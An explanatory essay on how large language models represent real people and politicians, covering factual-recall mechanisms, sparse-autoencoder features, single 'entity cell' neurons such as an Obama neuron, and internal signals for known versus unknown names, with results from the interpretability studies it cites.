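# How large AI models represent real people and politicians

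## How a language model comes to know about a person

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. That text mentions many people, including presidents, footballers, town councillors and private individuals who posted a phone number on a forum years ago. After training, a model can answer many questions about these people without internet access or documents to consult. It does this using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the information a model can produce from its weights alone.

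When a language model is given Barack Obama's name, its weights tend to produce the right continuations. The weights are only numbers, and nothing in them resembles a database row about him. In this field, "knowledge" means roughly this tendency and doesn't imply belief or awareness. How the weights represent a person is a scientific question, but it has also become a legal one because courts and regulators have to decide whether weights contain personal data and who is responsible when a chatbot falsely claims that someone committed a crime.

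### From a name to a prediction

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to change a model's answer about Obama's wife, using the prompt "Barack Obama is married to".

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. "Barack Obama is married to" might become "Bar", "ack", " Obama", " is", " married", " to". Common words and names often have their own token, and the tokenizer builds the rest from fragments. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note that "Emily" can be one token while "Emilee" is two, "Emi" and "lee". They ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter roll through 12 tokenizers and found only 4,052 that were a single token in all of them. Frequent names were more likely to be a single token. Among the more common names, 47.2% of those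 typical of white voters had a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those typical of Black voters, and a gap remained after adjusting for name frequency and length.

The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + neuron output

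Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In these models it moves information only forward, so the position of "to" can receive information from "Obama" but not the reverse. The neurons work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, " Michelle" is among the most probable tokens.

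What happens in between is less obvious. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied it in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 factual prompts each that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, the neurons load the vector at the last token of the name with material about the subject. Geva and colleagues checked this by translating the vector back into vocabulary words. For "Joe Montana" they got "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", none of which is in the name. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it.
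2. Information about the relation, here "married to", moves to the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers pulls the matching attribute out of the name's vector and into the final position.

The evidence for the ordering comes from experiments that blocked connections within the models. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from drawing on the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so even in these two models the account leaves the rest unexplained.

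The three-step account also does not carry over unchanged to newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on 17 models. The early neuron layers contributed most to recall in the GPT family and in most Llama models, but in the Qwen family early attention contributed more. The three steps are best taken as a sketch of how recall can work. All of these models have at most 14 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots may differ again.

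### What training leaves behind

A language model learns that Michelle is Obama's spouse by predicting text, without anyone entering the fact by hand. During training, the model predicts each next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If " Michelle" had a probability of 2%, the penalty is about 3.9; at 90% it is about 0.1. The model learns the pairing because it recurs across thousands of differently worded sentences, such as "Obama and his wife Michelle" and "Michelle Obama, who married Barack in 1992".

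In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process using invented people. They generated biographies with six facts per person, such as birthplace, university and employer, in many different phrasings. They then tested a small model on phrasings it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stalled at exactly the level expected without information about any individual. It began to link particular facts to particular names only after this plateau.

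The length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the stall, the model was building the attention patterns that connect a name to its facts. When the researchers gave a fresh model those patterns from the start, the stall disappeared. Making some people appear far more often than others shortened the stall, because the model could build these patterns from the frequent names, but it then learned about the rare ones more slowly.

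Real training data is extremely lopsided in this way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that CommonPool, a large set of captioned images from the web, mentions Donald Trump more than twice as often as any other celebrity. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had tagged every mention of every person and thing. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, which worked better than the page views of either. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the two often appeared together, and 7.4% overall. A politician whose spouse, party and birthplace appear in many articles has more of these shared passages than a dentist with only a staff page and a wedding announcement.

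The largest models may store most facts about obscure subjects but have more trouble recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce it when asked. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the original Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-read pages and 94.5% from the least-read. When asked plain questions about the stored facts, in both directions and without reasoning first, it answered correctly for 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

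I would be careful about stretching that result to private citizens, who mostly have no Wikipedia page at all, even a little-read one.

 

However, models do retain some text about private people. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of an open model, Pythia-6.9b. Given the words that came just before each one in the original document, the model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest Pythia model they tested, with about a fortieth of the parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

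### Four places a statement can come from

Everything so far concerns the weights. A person using a chatbot sees the output of a larger product, and the weights are only one part of it. Suppose a user asks where Ellen Marsh works, Marsh being an invented private citizen, and the reply is "I don't have any information about where Ellen Marsh works." At least four things could have produced that sentence:

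- **The weights.** Training left no usable link between the name and an employer, and the model's later training made an admission of this more likely than a guess.
- **A web search or supplied document.** The product ran a search and pasted the results into the prompt. None of them named an employer, and the model summarised what was there.
- **The operator's instructions.** The operator, meaning the company that runs the chatbot, placed hidden text ahead of the conversation that tells the model to give this answer about private people's workplaces.
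- **An output filter.** The model did produce the employer's name. Separate software caught it and put a stock sentence in its place, without changing the weights.

The difference matters when Marsh wants something done. If a filter is hiding the fact, it is still in the weights, and another product built on the same model could print it. If the answer came from a search, retraining the model wouldn't help. The difference also matters for false statements, though an invented conviction and one copied from a defamatory web page can look identical on screen.

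A document in the prompt competes with the model's weights and does not simply replace them. Gottesman and colleagues showed this by giving one of their models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counting how often it repeated the false answer. Early in training it did so 58 to 78% of the time. Later it did so less often, especially when the true pair, such as France and Paris, was frequent in the training data. The model had one billion parameters and no chatbot training, so the percentages mean little for commercial products.

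To study the weights alone, researchers usually download an open model and run it with no search, hidden instructions or filter. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial chatbot.

### Looking inside

An activation is a number that a model computes while processing a particular input. A neuron is a single unit in a model's layers, with one activation per position in the text. It compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern, and the better the match, the more strongly it adds a second fixed pattern to the vector. Some neurons respond to recognisable things, but a neuron can respond to more than one. In the Qwen model that Yona and colleagues examined, the same neuron ranked top for both the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

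For this reason, many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one concept, and it is often spread over many neurons. In a toy example, one neuron's activation rises for "Madrid" and "football", and another's rises for "Madrid" and "opera". Of these three words, only "Madrid" raises both, so the direction in which both activations increase can serve as a feature for Madrid.

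Real models have far too many neurons for anyone to find such directions by eye. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break activations down into features, few of which are active at once. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most of them. Training penalises two things, the error of the approximation and the total amount of feature activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and others to famous people.

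The method misses many concepts, especially rare ones. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. So not finding a feature for a private citizen is very weak evidence that the model has no information about them.

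A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, trained to read a property off a model's activations. For example, one could record the activations at the end of 1,000 names of athletes and musicians, train a probe on 800 of them to tell the two groups apart, and test it on the other 200. If it does well on those 200, something in the activations tracks whether a person is an athlete or a musician. This does not show that the model uses that information, because the later layers might ignore it. Choe and colleagues note that this limit is why the field turned to causal tests.

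Those tests are called interventions. Researchers change an activation while the model runs to see whether it causes the behaviour. Geva and colleagues did this when they cut links. Yona and colleagues flipped the sign of a single neuron's activation, and the model stopped recalling most facts about Obama but still recalled facts about Trump. Steering is an intervention meant to push outputs in a chosen direction. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

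Only an intervention can show that the model uses a piece of information, but interventions can also mislead. The bridge result came from setting a feature to ten times its maximum, which ordinary text never does, so it shows what the feature can do but is weaker evidence of what it usually does. A null result is also hard to interpret. In one Qwen-based model, Choe and colleagues corrupted the attention layer that had looked most important and saw almost no change, but recall dropped substantially when they blocked five attention layers in a row. The information had probably taken another route when only one layer was corrupted.

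These tools let researchers ask more specific questions about people, such as whether any one neuron or feature stands for a single person, how recognising a name differs from recalling facts about its owner, and why models make facts up. Researchers can also ask where the activations represent a politician's ideology, and at what point an association with a party becomes political slant in the answers. The legal disputes depend on some of the same facts, including whether weights that can reproduce a phone number contain personal data, and what a company knew when its chatbot defamed someone. The people concerned may also want to know whether anyone can correct what a model says about them, or remove everything it has learned about them.

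## Neurons and features that stand for one person

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that becomes very active whenever a text mentions Barack Obama. The neuron might be dedicated to him. It might also respond to every US president, or to the string "Obama" whoever it refers to, and recordings from texts about Obama alone would look the same in each case. Four tests help to tell these apart, and they apply to features as well as neurons:

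- Selectivity: the neuron responds to Obama and stays quiet for everyone else, including people close to him such as Joe Biden or Michelle Obama.
- Invariance: it responds to him however he appears, whether as "Barack Obama", as a misspelling, in Arabic script or, if the model takes images, in a photograph.
- Necessity: suppressing it removes the model's recall of facts about Obama and leaves its recall about other people alone.
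- Sufficiency: activating it when his name is absent brings those facts back.

Researchers can check selectivity and invariance by recording activations, but testing necessity and sufficiency requires interventions, which much of the best-known work on person representations did not include. All four properties are matters of degree, and there is no agreed threshold for any of them. For example, a neuron that is ten times as active for Obama as for Biden is more selective than one that is twice as active.

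### Celebrity cells in the brain

Neuroscientists asked whether one neuron could stand for one person before AI researchers did. They use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one very specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings in *Nature* of somewhat similar cells in patients with electrodes deep in their brains. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, to a sketch of her and to her written name. Another responded to Jennifer Aniston.

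The Halle Berry neuron does very well on invariance because it responds to both her face and her written name, which look nothing alike. Selectivity is harder to judge because a patient can only view a limited number of pictures in a session, and a neuron that responds to one celebrity might also respond to others who weren't shown. The same group later described a neuron for Star Wars, a theme with many characters. *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, the group's 2008 paper, rejected the label "grandmother cell". "Sparse" here means that only a small share of neurons responds to any one concept, but that share can include more than one neuron, and each neuron can respond to more than one concept. Quiroga later called them "concept cells". The 2005 team recorded these neurons without silencing or stimulating them, so the recordings cannot establish necessity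 or sufficiency.

### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In the half of CLIP that processes images, one neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Others responded to Jesus and to Hitler. Different versions of CLIP had neurons for different people, and Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found one in every version. This may be partly because the training data came from 2019. Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

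The Trump neuron responded to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. To find out how selective it was, the researchers hand-labelled about 650 images that covered its whole range of activation. They measured activation in standard deviations, a unit based on how much its activation normally varies across images. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. At lower activations, more of the images were about other subjects.

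They also collected photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches at a microphone, to keep the setting roughly constant. Trump's photographs had the highest median activation, followed by those of Mike Pence, his vice president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist. Hillary Clinton ranked above Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, which fits a neuron that tracks who appears alongside Trump better than one that tracks his party. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced activations at least four standard deviations below zero. The researchers had first noticed this in only four images, so they tested the top ten results from new image searches for each of "black rights" and "gay rights". Most produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

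The Trump neuron is as invariant as the Halle Berry neuron. It is selective for Trump, but in a graded way. Goh and colleagues compare a person neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. Their case study examines what activates the neuron, so it doesn't establish that CLIP would fail to recognise Trump without it.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The model represents them through combinations of neurons, and the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how it represents Pence. In this distributed code, the pattern across many neurons identifies the person, and each neuron also helps to represent other things. A distributed code can represent far more people than dedicated neurons can. With one neuron per person, a model with 1,000 neurons could represent 1,000 people. If it instead used a different set of ten active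 neurons for each person, it would have more than 10²³ sets to choose from, although in practice people with overlapping sets would be easy to confuse.

### Features for famous people in Claude 3 Sonnet

Because a distributed code is hard to read neuron by neuron, researchers look for features instead. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein, Rosalind Franklin and the aviator Amelia Earhart, among others. These features responded to descriptions and historical context as well as to names. Earhart's, for example, was active on text about her disappearance in 1937.

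Most of these features do not closely match any single neuron. For a random sample of features from their smallest autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues searched all the earlier layers for the neuron whose activation followed the feature most closely. For 82% of the sampled features, the correlation with that neuron was 0.3 or less, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

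Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often the concept comes up. To check for a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it, and a human judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly generous, since an explanation such as "physicists of the mid-20th century, especially Feynman" would have been just specific enough to count.

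They ran this check on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in data resembling the autoencoder's training text. In all four categories, a dictionary (the full set of features one autoencoder has learned) became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of working features. The count of working features excludes those that never activate, which made up about 65% of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features.

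| Features in the autoencoder | Working features | Frequency at which a feature becomes likelier than not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a politician whose name appears once in every five million tokens would probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but probably not in the other two. However, the four categories did not include people. The researchers chose concepts with a single unambiguous name, and "John Smith" is more ambiguous than "mercury". Many people can share a common name, so how often it appears is a poor guide to how often any one of them is mentioned.

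The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. A feature for a person could split in the same way, for example into Obama as candidate, president and author. So "the Obama feature" may only make sense relative to a particular dictionary. Several broader features can also fully specify a person who has no feature of their own. For example, "US senator", "Vermont" and "independent" would together pick out Bernie Sanders.

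There is some evidence on whether a model needs these features to answer questions about a person. Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

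The Bryant feature behaves roughly as a dedicated feature should, but it works together with features for his team, his city and his state, any of which could also be active in a question about someone else. Templeton and colleagues warn that they picked an example that worked well. On some other prompts, the method found features related to trivia questions in general or to the form of the output. As for whether a feature is sufficient by itself, steering Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what it talked about, which is easier than getting it to recall a correct fact about a particular person.

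### The search for entity cells

In April 2026, Yona and colleagues returned to single neurons and ran the full set of tests, looking for what they call entity cells. An entity cell is a neuron that responds selectively to one named entity, such as a person or a city, and affects recall of facts about it. They tested seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters: three Qwen models, OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA. They used 200 popular entities: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them film titles.

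To find a candidate for Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of his name. Some neurons are always busy, so they first put the activations on a common scale using 399 generic prompts:

z = (activation − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

A z of 10 means that the neuron is ten standard deviations above its usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score across the prompts about Trump:

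score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate. Here are two invented neurons, with two prompts each:

| | z, first prompt | z, second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Neuron B is more active on average, but its response depends on which attribute the prompt mentions, so neuron A ranks higher. That makes sense if the aim is to find a neuron that responds to Trump in any context.

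Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity to calculate the score, so a small standard deviation can be luck. A third neuron with z values of 2.00 and 2.02 would score about 404 and rank above both of the others while barely responding to Trump. The researchers acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable. The score also doesn't measure selectivity, so evidence of that has to come from the later tests. It compares Trump prompts with generic prompts but not with prompts about other politicians, so a neuron that responds equally to every president could rank first for each of them.

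In Qwen2.5-7B, the model that gave the clearest results, 99% of the candidate neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The method ranked the neurons of all layers together, so it did not force this result. The two exceptions were for the entries "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary English words.

#### Suppressing the Obama cell

The candidate neuron for Obama is number 10941 in layer 2. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and rephrasings of his name. It also found a single neuron for Paris written in several scripts, and a single neuron for the FBI's acronym and full name. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on how a name is written, although it covers only a few entities.

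To test whether the model needs the Obama neuron to recall facts about him, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by a number that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. They scored recall so that 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's. At −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump was 0.996. The model still continued the prompts fluently.

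Setting the activation to zero would remove the neuron's contribution. Multiplying it by −3 instead makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual pattern, three times as strongly, which could distort the vector and disrupt recall even if the model has other ways of identifying Obama. So the experiment shows that this neuron has a lot of influence over recall about Obama in particular, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron.

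The researchers then ran the same kind of check on all 200 candidates, and 131 passed, meaning that suppression caused a substantial loss specific to the entity without breaking the model. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48, or 54%) than for the other large groups, such as places (56 of 82, or 68%). Among political figures, Lincoln, Jefferson, Al Gore, Obama and Trump passed, while Washington, Madison, George W. Bush and Aung San Suu Kyi did not. The model presumably has plenty of facts about George Washington, so a failed check probably reflects how the model retrieves facts more than whether it has them.

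"People" is also a loose category in this list. The 26 include Thor, Krishna and Rama, as well as bare first names such as David, Jacob and Peter. The clear present-day public figures are Gore, Obama, Trump, Billy Joel, Will Smith and the wrestler Chris Jericho.

#### Activating it without the name

The sufficiency test used questions with the name replaced by "X", such as "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of "X", the researchers first put in an average vector computed over many entities, which in effect marks X as some well-known thing. They then set the Obama neuron to a value typical of text about him, or amplified it further. The model passed if the first token of the right answer was among its five most probable next tokens.

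The researchers had 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression check. The model answered only 109 correctly when given the real name, and they report injection results for those. With the average vector alone, the model answered 1.8% correctly, and adding a neuron that belonged to a different entity gave the same result. Adding the correct neuron raised this to 63.3%, or 69 questions. One neuron was usually enough. Of the 79 entities behind these questions, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with up to five.

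This is the best evidence in the study, because the wrong-neuron control also tests whether the neuron is selective. If the Obama neuron only meant "politician" or "famous American", it would be unlikely to bring out Michelle rather than some other name. But 63.3% is a best-case result, because for each entity the researchers tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the one that worked best. They say a fixed strength might give lower results.

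### Troy, New Mexico and other models

Helen of Troy and the city of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the method records activations at the last token of the name. A neuron that detects the word "Troy" would therefore produce the same result. The Troy neuron passed the suppression check for the city but failed it for Helen, so there is little reason to say it represents her.

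However, the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different top neurons. The New Mexico neuron is in layer 4, by which point attention has had several chances to bring in the word "New". I think that the method finds some neurons specific to an entity and others specific to a word, and that the suppression check filters out some of the word neurons. It can't filter out a word neuron when the word and the entity nearly always occur together, as is roughly the case for "Obama".

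The results don't carry over well to other model families, which is the larger problem. The table counts an injection as a success if it restored the answer's probability to at least 30% of what it was with the real name, and beat both the wrong neuron and no injection by a set margin.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
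| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

OLMo ranked second, but suppressing the target's neuron there also hurt recall about the control entity. In the four models outside the Qwen family, altered spellings, acronyms and translations led back to the same neuron only 30 to 50% of the time. After additional training to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. But in the newer Qwen3-8B, injecting the Obama neuron had little effect, and the comparison between Obama and Trump was so noisy that the researchers showed London and Paris instead.

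This has at least two possible explanations. Llama may have no dedicated neuron for Obama and instead represent him across many neurons. Or it may have one that the method misses because it ranks neurons individually, using two prompts. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data might be responsible, but leave the question open.

All 200 entities were also popular. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly half a million neurons, which it uses for grammar, arithmetic and computer code as well as people. There are many more named people on the web than that, so the model can't have a dedicated neuron for each of them. Whatever it has learned about a town councillor must be represented by neurons that also represent other things.

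### An access point or a store?

The experiments suggest that the Obama neuron does not itself contain the model's knowledge of Obama. The neuron always adds the same pattern, so it can't by itself output "Michelle" when the question is about his spouse and "Hawaii" when it is about his birthplace. Later layers have to combine the pattern with the question to produce the fact. The neuron is in layer 2 of a 28-layer model, so most of this processing can happen after it.

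Yona and colleagues therefore describe entity cells as access points. The neuron works something like a card in a library catalogue. If someone removes the card, readers can't look up the book, but it is still on the shelf. Facts such as the person's spouse and birthplace would be stored in whatever weights supply them once the model has identified the person. Suppressing or activating the neuron can't show whether it stores facts itself, because the results would be the same either way as long as recall passes through it.

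One way to separate the two would be to refer to Obama without using his name. If the facts are stored elsewhere, a model with the neuron suppressed might still answer "Michelle" when asked who the wife of the 44th president is. The published prompts don't test this, because they all either name the entity or put X in its place. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to delete facts about a person, and it comes up again in the legal argument over what weights contain. Whether the model recognises a name as familiar is a separate question, and models appear to have a separate signal for it.

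A single access point also doesn't rule out a distributed code. A model could identify Obama with one neuron in layer 2 and represent him across thousands of neurons by layer 15. Templeton and colleagues took their features from the middle of Sonnet, while the Qwen neurons are near the start, so the two findings concern different stages of processing in different models.

### Naming a neuron after its strongest examples

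Researchers usually label a neuron or feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Goh and colleagues point out that weaker activations are much more common than strong ones, so a label based on the top examples describes rare cases. Sceptics can fairly object that the "Trump neuron" mostly responds to things only loosely related to Trump.

A CLIP neuron that Goh and colleagues examined illustrates this objection. It responds most strongly to flags and names of African countries, especially Ghana, so "East Africa" or "Ghana" would be a natural label. But at moderate activation levels, which account for far more of its activity, it seems to respond mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Anyone who relied on the label would miss what the neuron usually does. Similarly, naming a neuron after a politician could lead readers to overlook that it also responds to the politician's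 allies, critics and supporters.

Templeton and colleagues found the same drop-off in features. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features fit the feature's label. Passages with strong activations fit nearly perfectly, and those with weak activations fit less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does, and that very weak ones may not mean much. Rounding the weakest activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate.

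*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports that reply with measurements of neurons in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, where most of its neurons are, raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one clearly dominant function. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

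I find this convincing about neurons in general but less so about people. Rare names barely affect an average over all text. If the model uses weak activations to represent people who have no dedicated neuron, as CLIP does with Pence, then removing those activations could erase its representations of thousands of obscure people while barely changing the average. A test of selectivity should also compare a passage about Obama with one about Biden, which is harder to tell apart from it than random text is. The label "Trump neuron" is defensible as shorthand for what drives a neuron's largest effects, but it doesn't describe everything the neuron responds to.

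### Where the methods stand

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to study neurons or features. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of both in Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret, typically because they responded in several unrelated contexts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, often with smaller related ones. He also retrained an older image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. In the small versions one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

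If models represent people the way they represent cars, a small model would have a neuron for American politicians in general, and a large one would have separate neurons for more individual politicians. Entity cells would then be more common in today's largest models than in the seven-billion-parameter models Yona and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have checked this for people. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages too literally, because they depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong commenter testingthewaters (2026) thinks that much of Goodfire's work will probably transfer, but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished designs.

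The large companies have meanwhile moved away from complete inventories. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 to work on problems more directly related to safety. Anthropic's team, which produced the Sonnet features, had the long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need other ways to notice misbehaviour. Another is the demand for investigations after real incidents, when people want to know what a model was "thinking"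 at the time.

Some newer tools don't require finding individual neurons or features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more of its information the description must have carried. Applied at the end of a politician's name, such a tool might produce a readable list of what the model has retrieved about them, including things that no single neuron or feature stands for. However, the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. The descriptions also don't identify which neurons to suppress, so a researcher testing necessity would still have to change the activations.

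## Recognising a name, recalling facts and inventing them

If you ask a chatbot which sport Michael Jordan plays, it will answer basketball. If you ask about Michael Batkin, a name it should have no facts about, a good chatbot will say that it doesn't know, and a worse one might answer pickleball. Here, recognition means treating a name as one the model has facts about, recall means producing a true fact about the person, and invention means producing a plausible statement without having the fact. Researchers call invention hallucination or confabulation.

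The reply alone is often not enough to distinguish recognising a name, recalling a fact and inventing one. If a model guesses that a US senator used to be a lawyer, it will often be right, and the guess will look like recall. "I don't know" can mean that the model didn't recognise the name, or that it recognised the name but couldn't produce the fact. Experiments on the model's activations therefore give better evidence.

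### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a known-entity signal, an internal signal of whether the model recognises a name as one it has facts about. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

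They then used sparse autoencoders to get the features active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Suppose a feature is active on 90% of known basketball players and 10% of unknown ones. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a score of 0.8. If the same feature is active on 50% of known songs and 20% of unknown ones, its score for songs is 0.3. The researchers ranked features by their lowest category score, so this one would count as 0.3. This rules out features that only detect famous basketball players. To find features for unknown names, they subtracted the known share from the unknown share.

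The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Most readers would still know who "Michael Joordan" was, so the feature seems to track whether a name looks familiar, which usually but not always coincides with having facts about its owner.

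To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chatbot version of Gemma on 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the smaller model refuse almost every time, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights cut refusals sharply. Amplifying the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. But it lowered the refusal rate only slightly across the 100 questions.

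The interventions were also very strong, about twice the size of the model's whole activation vector at that point. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

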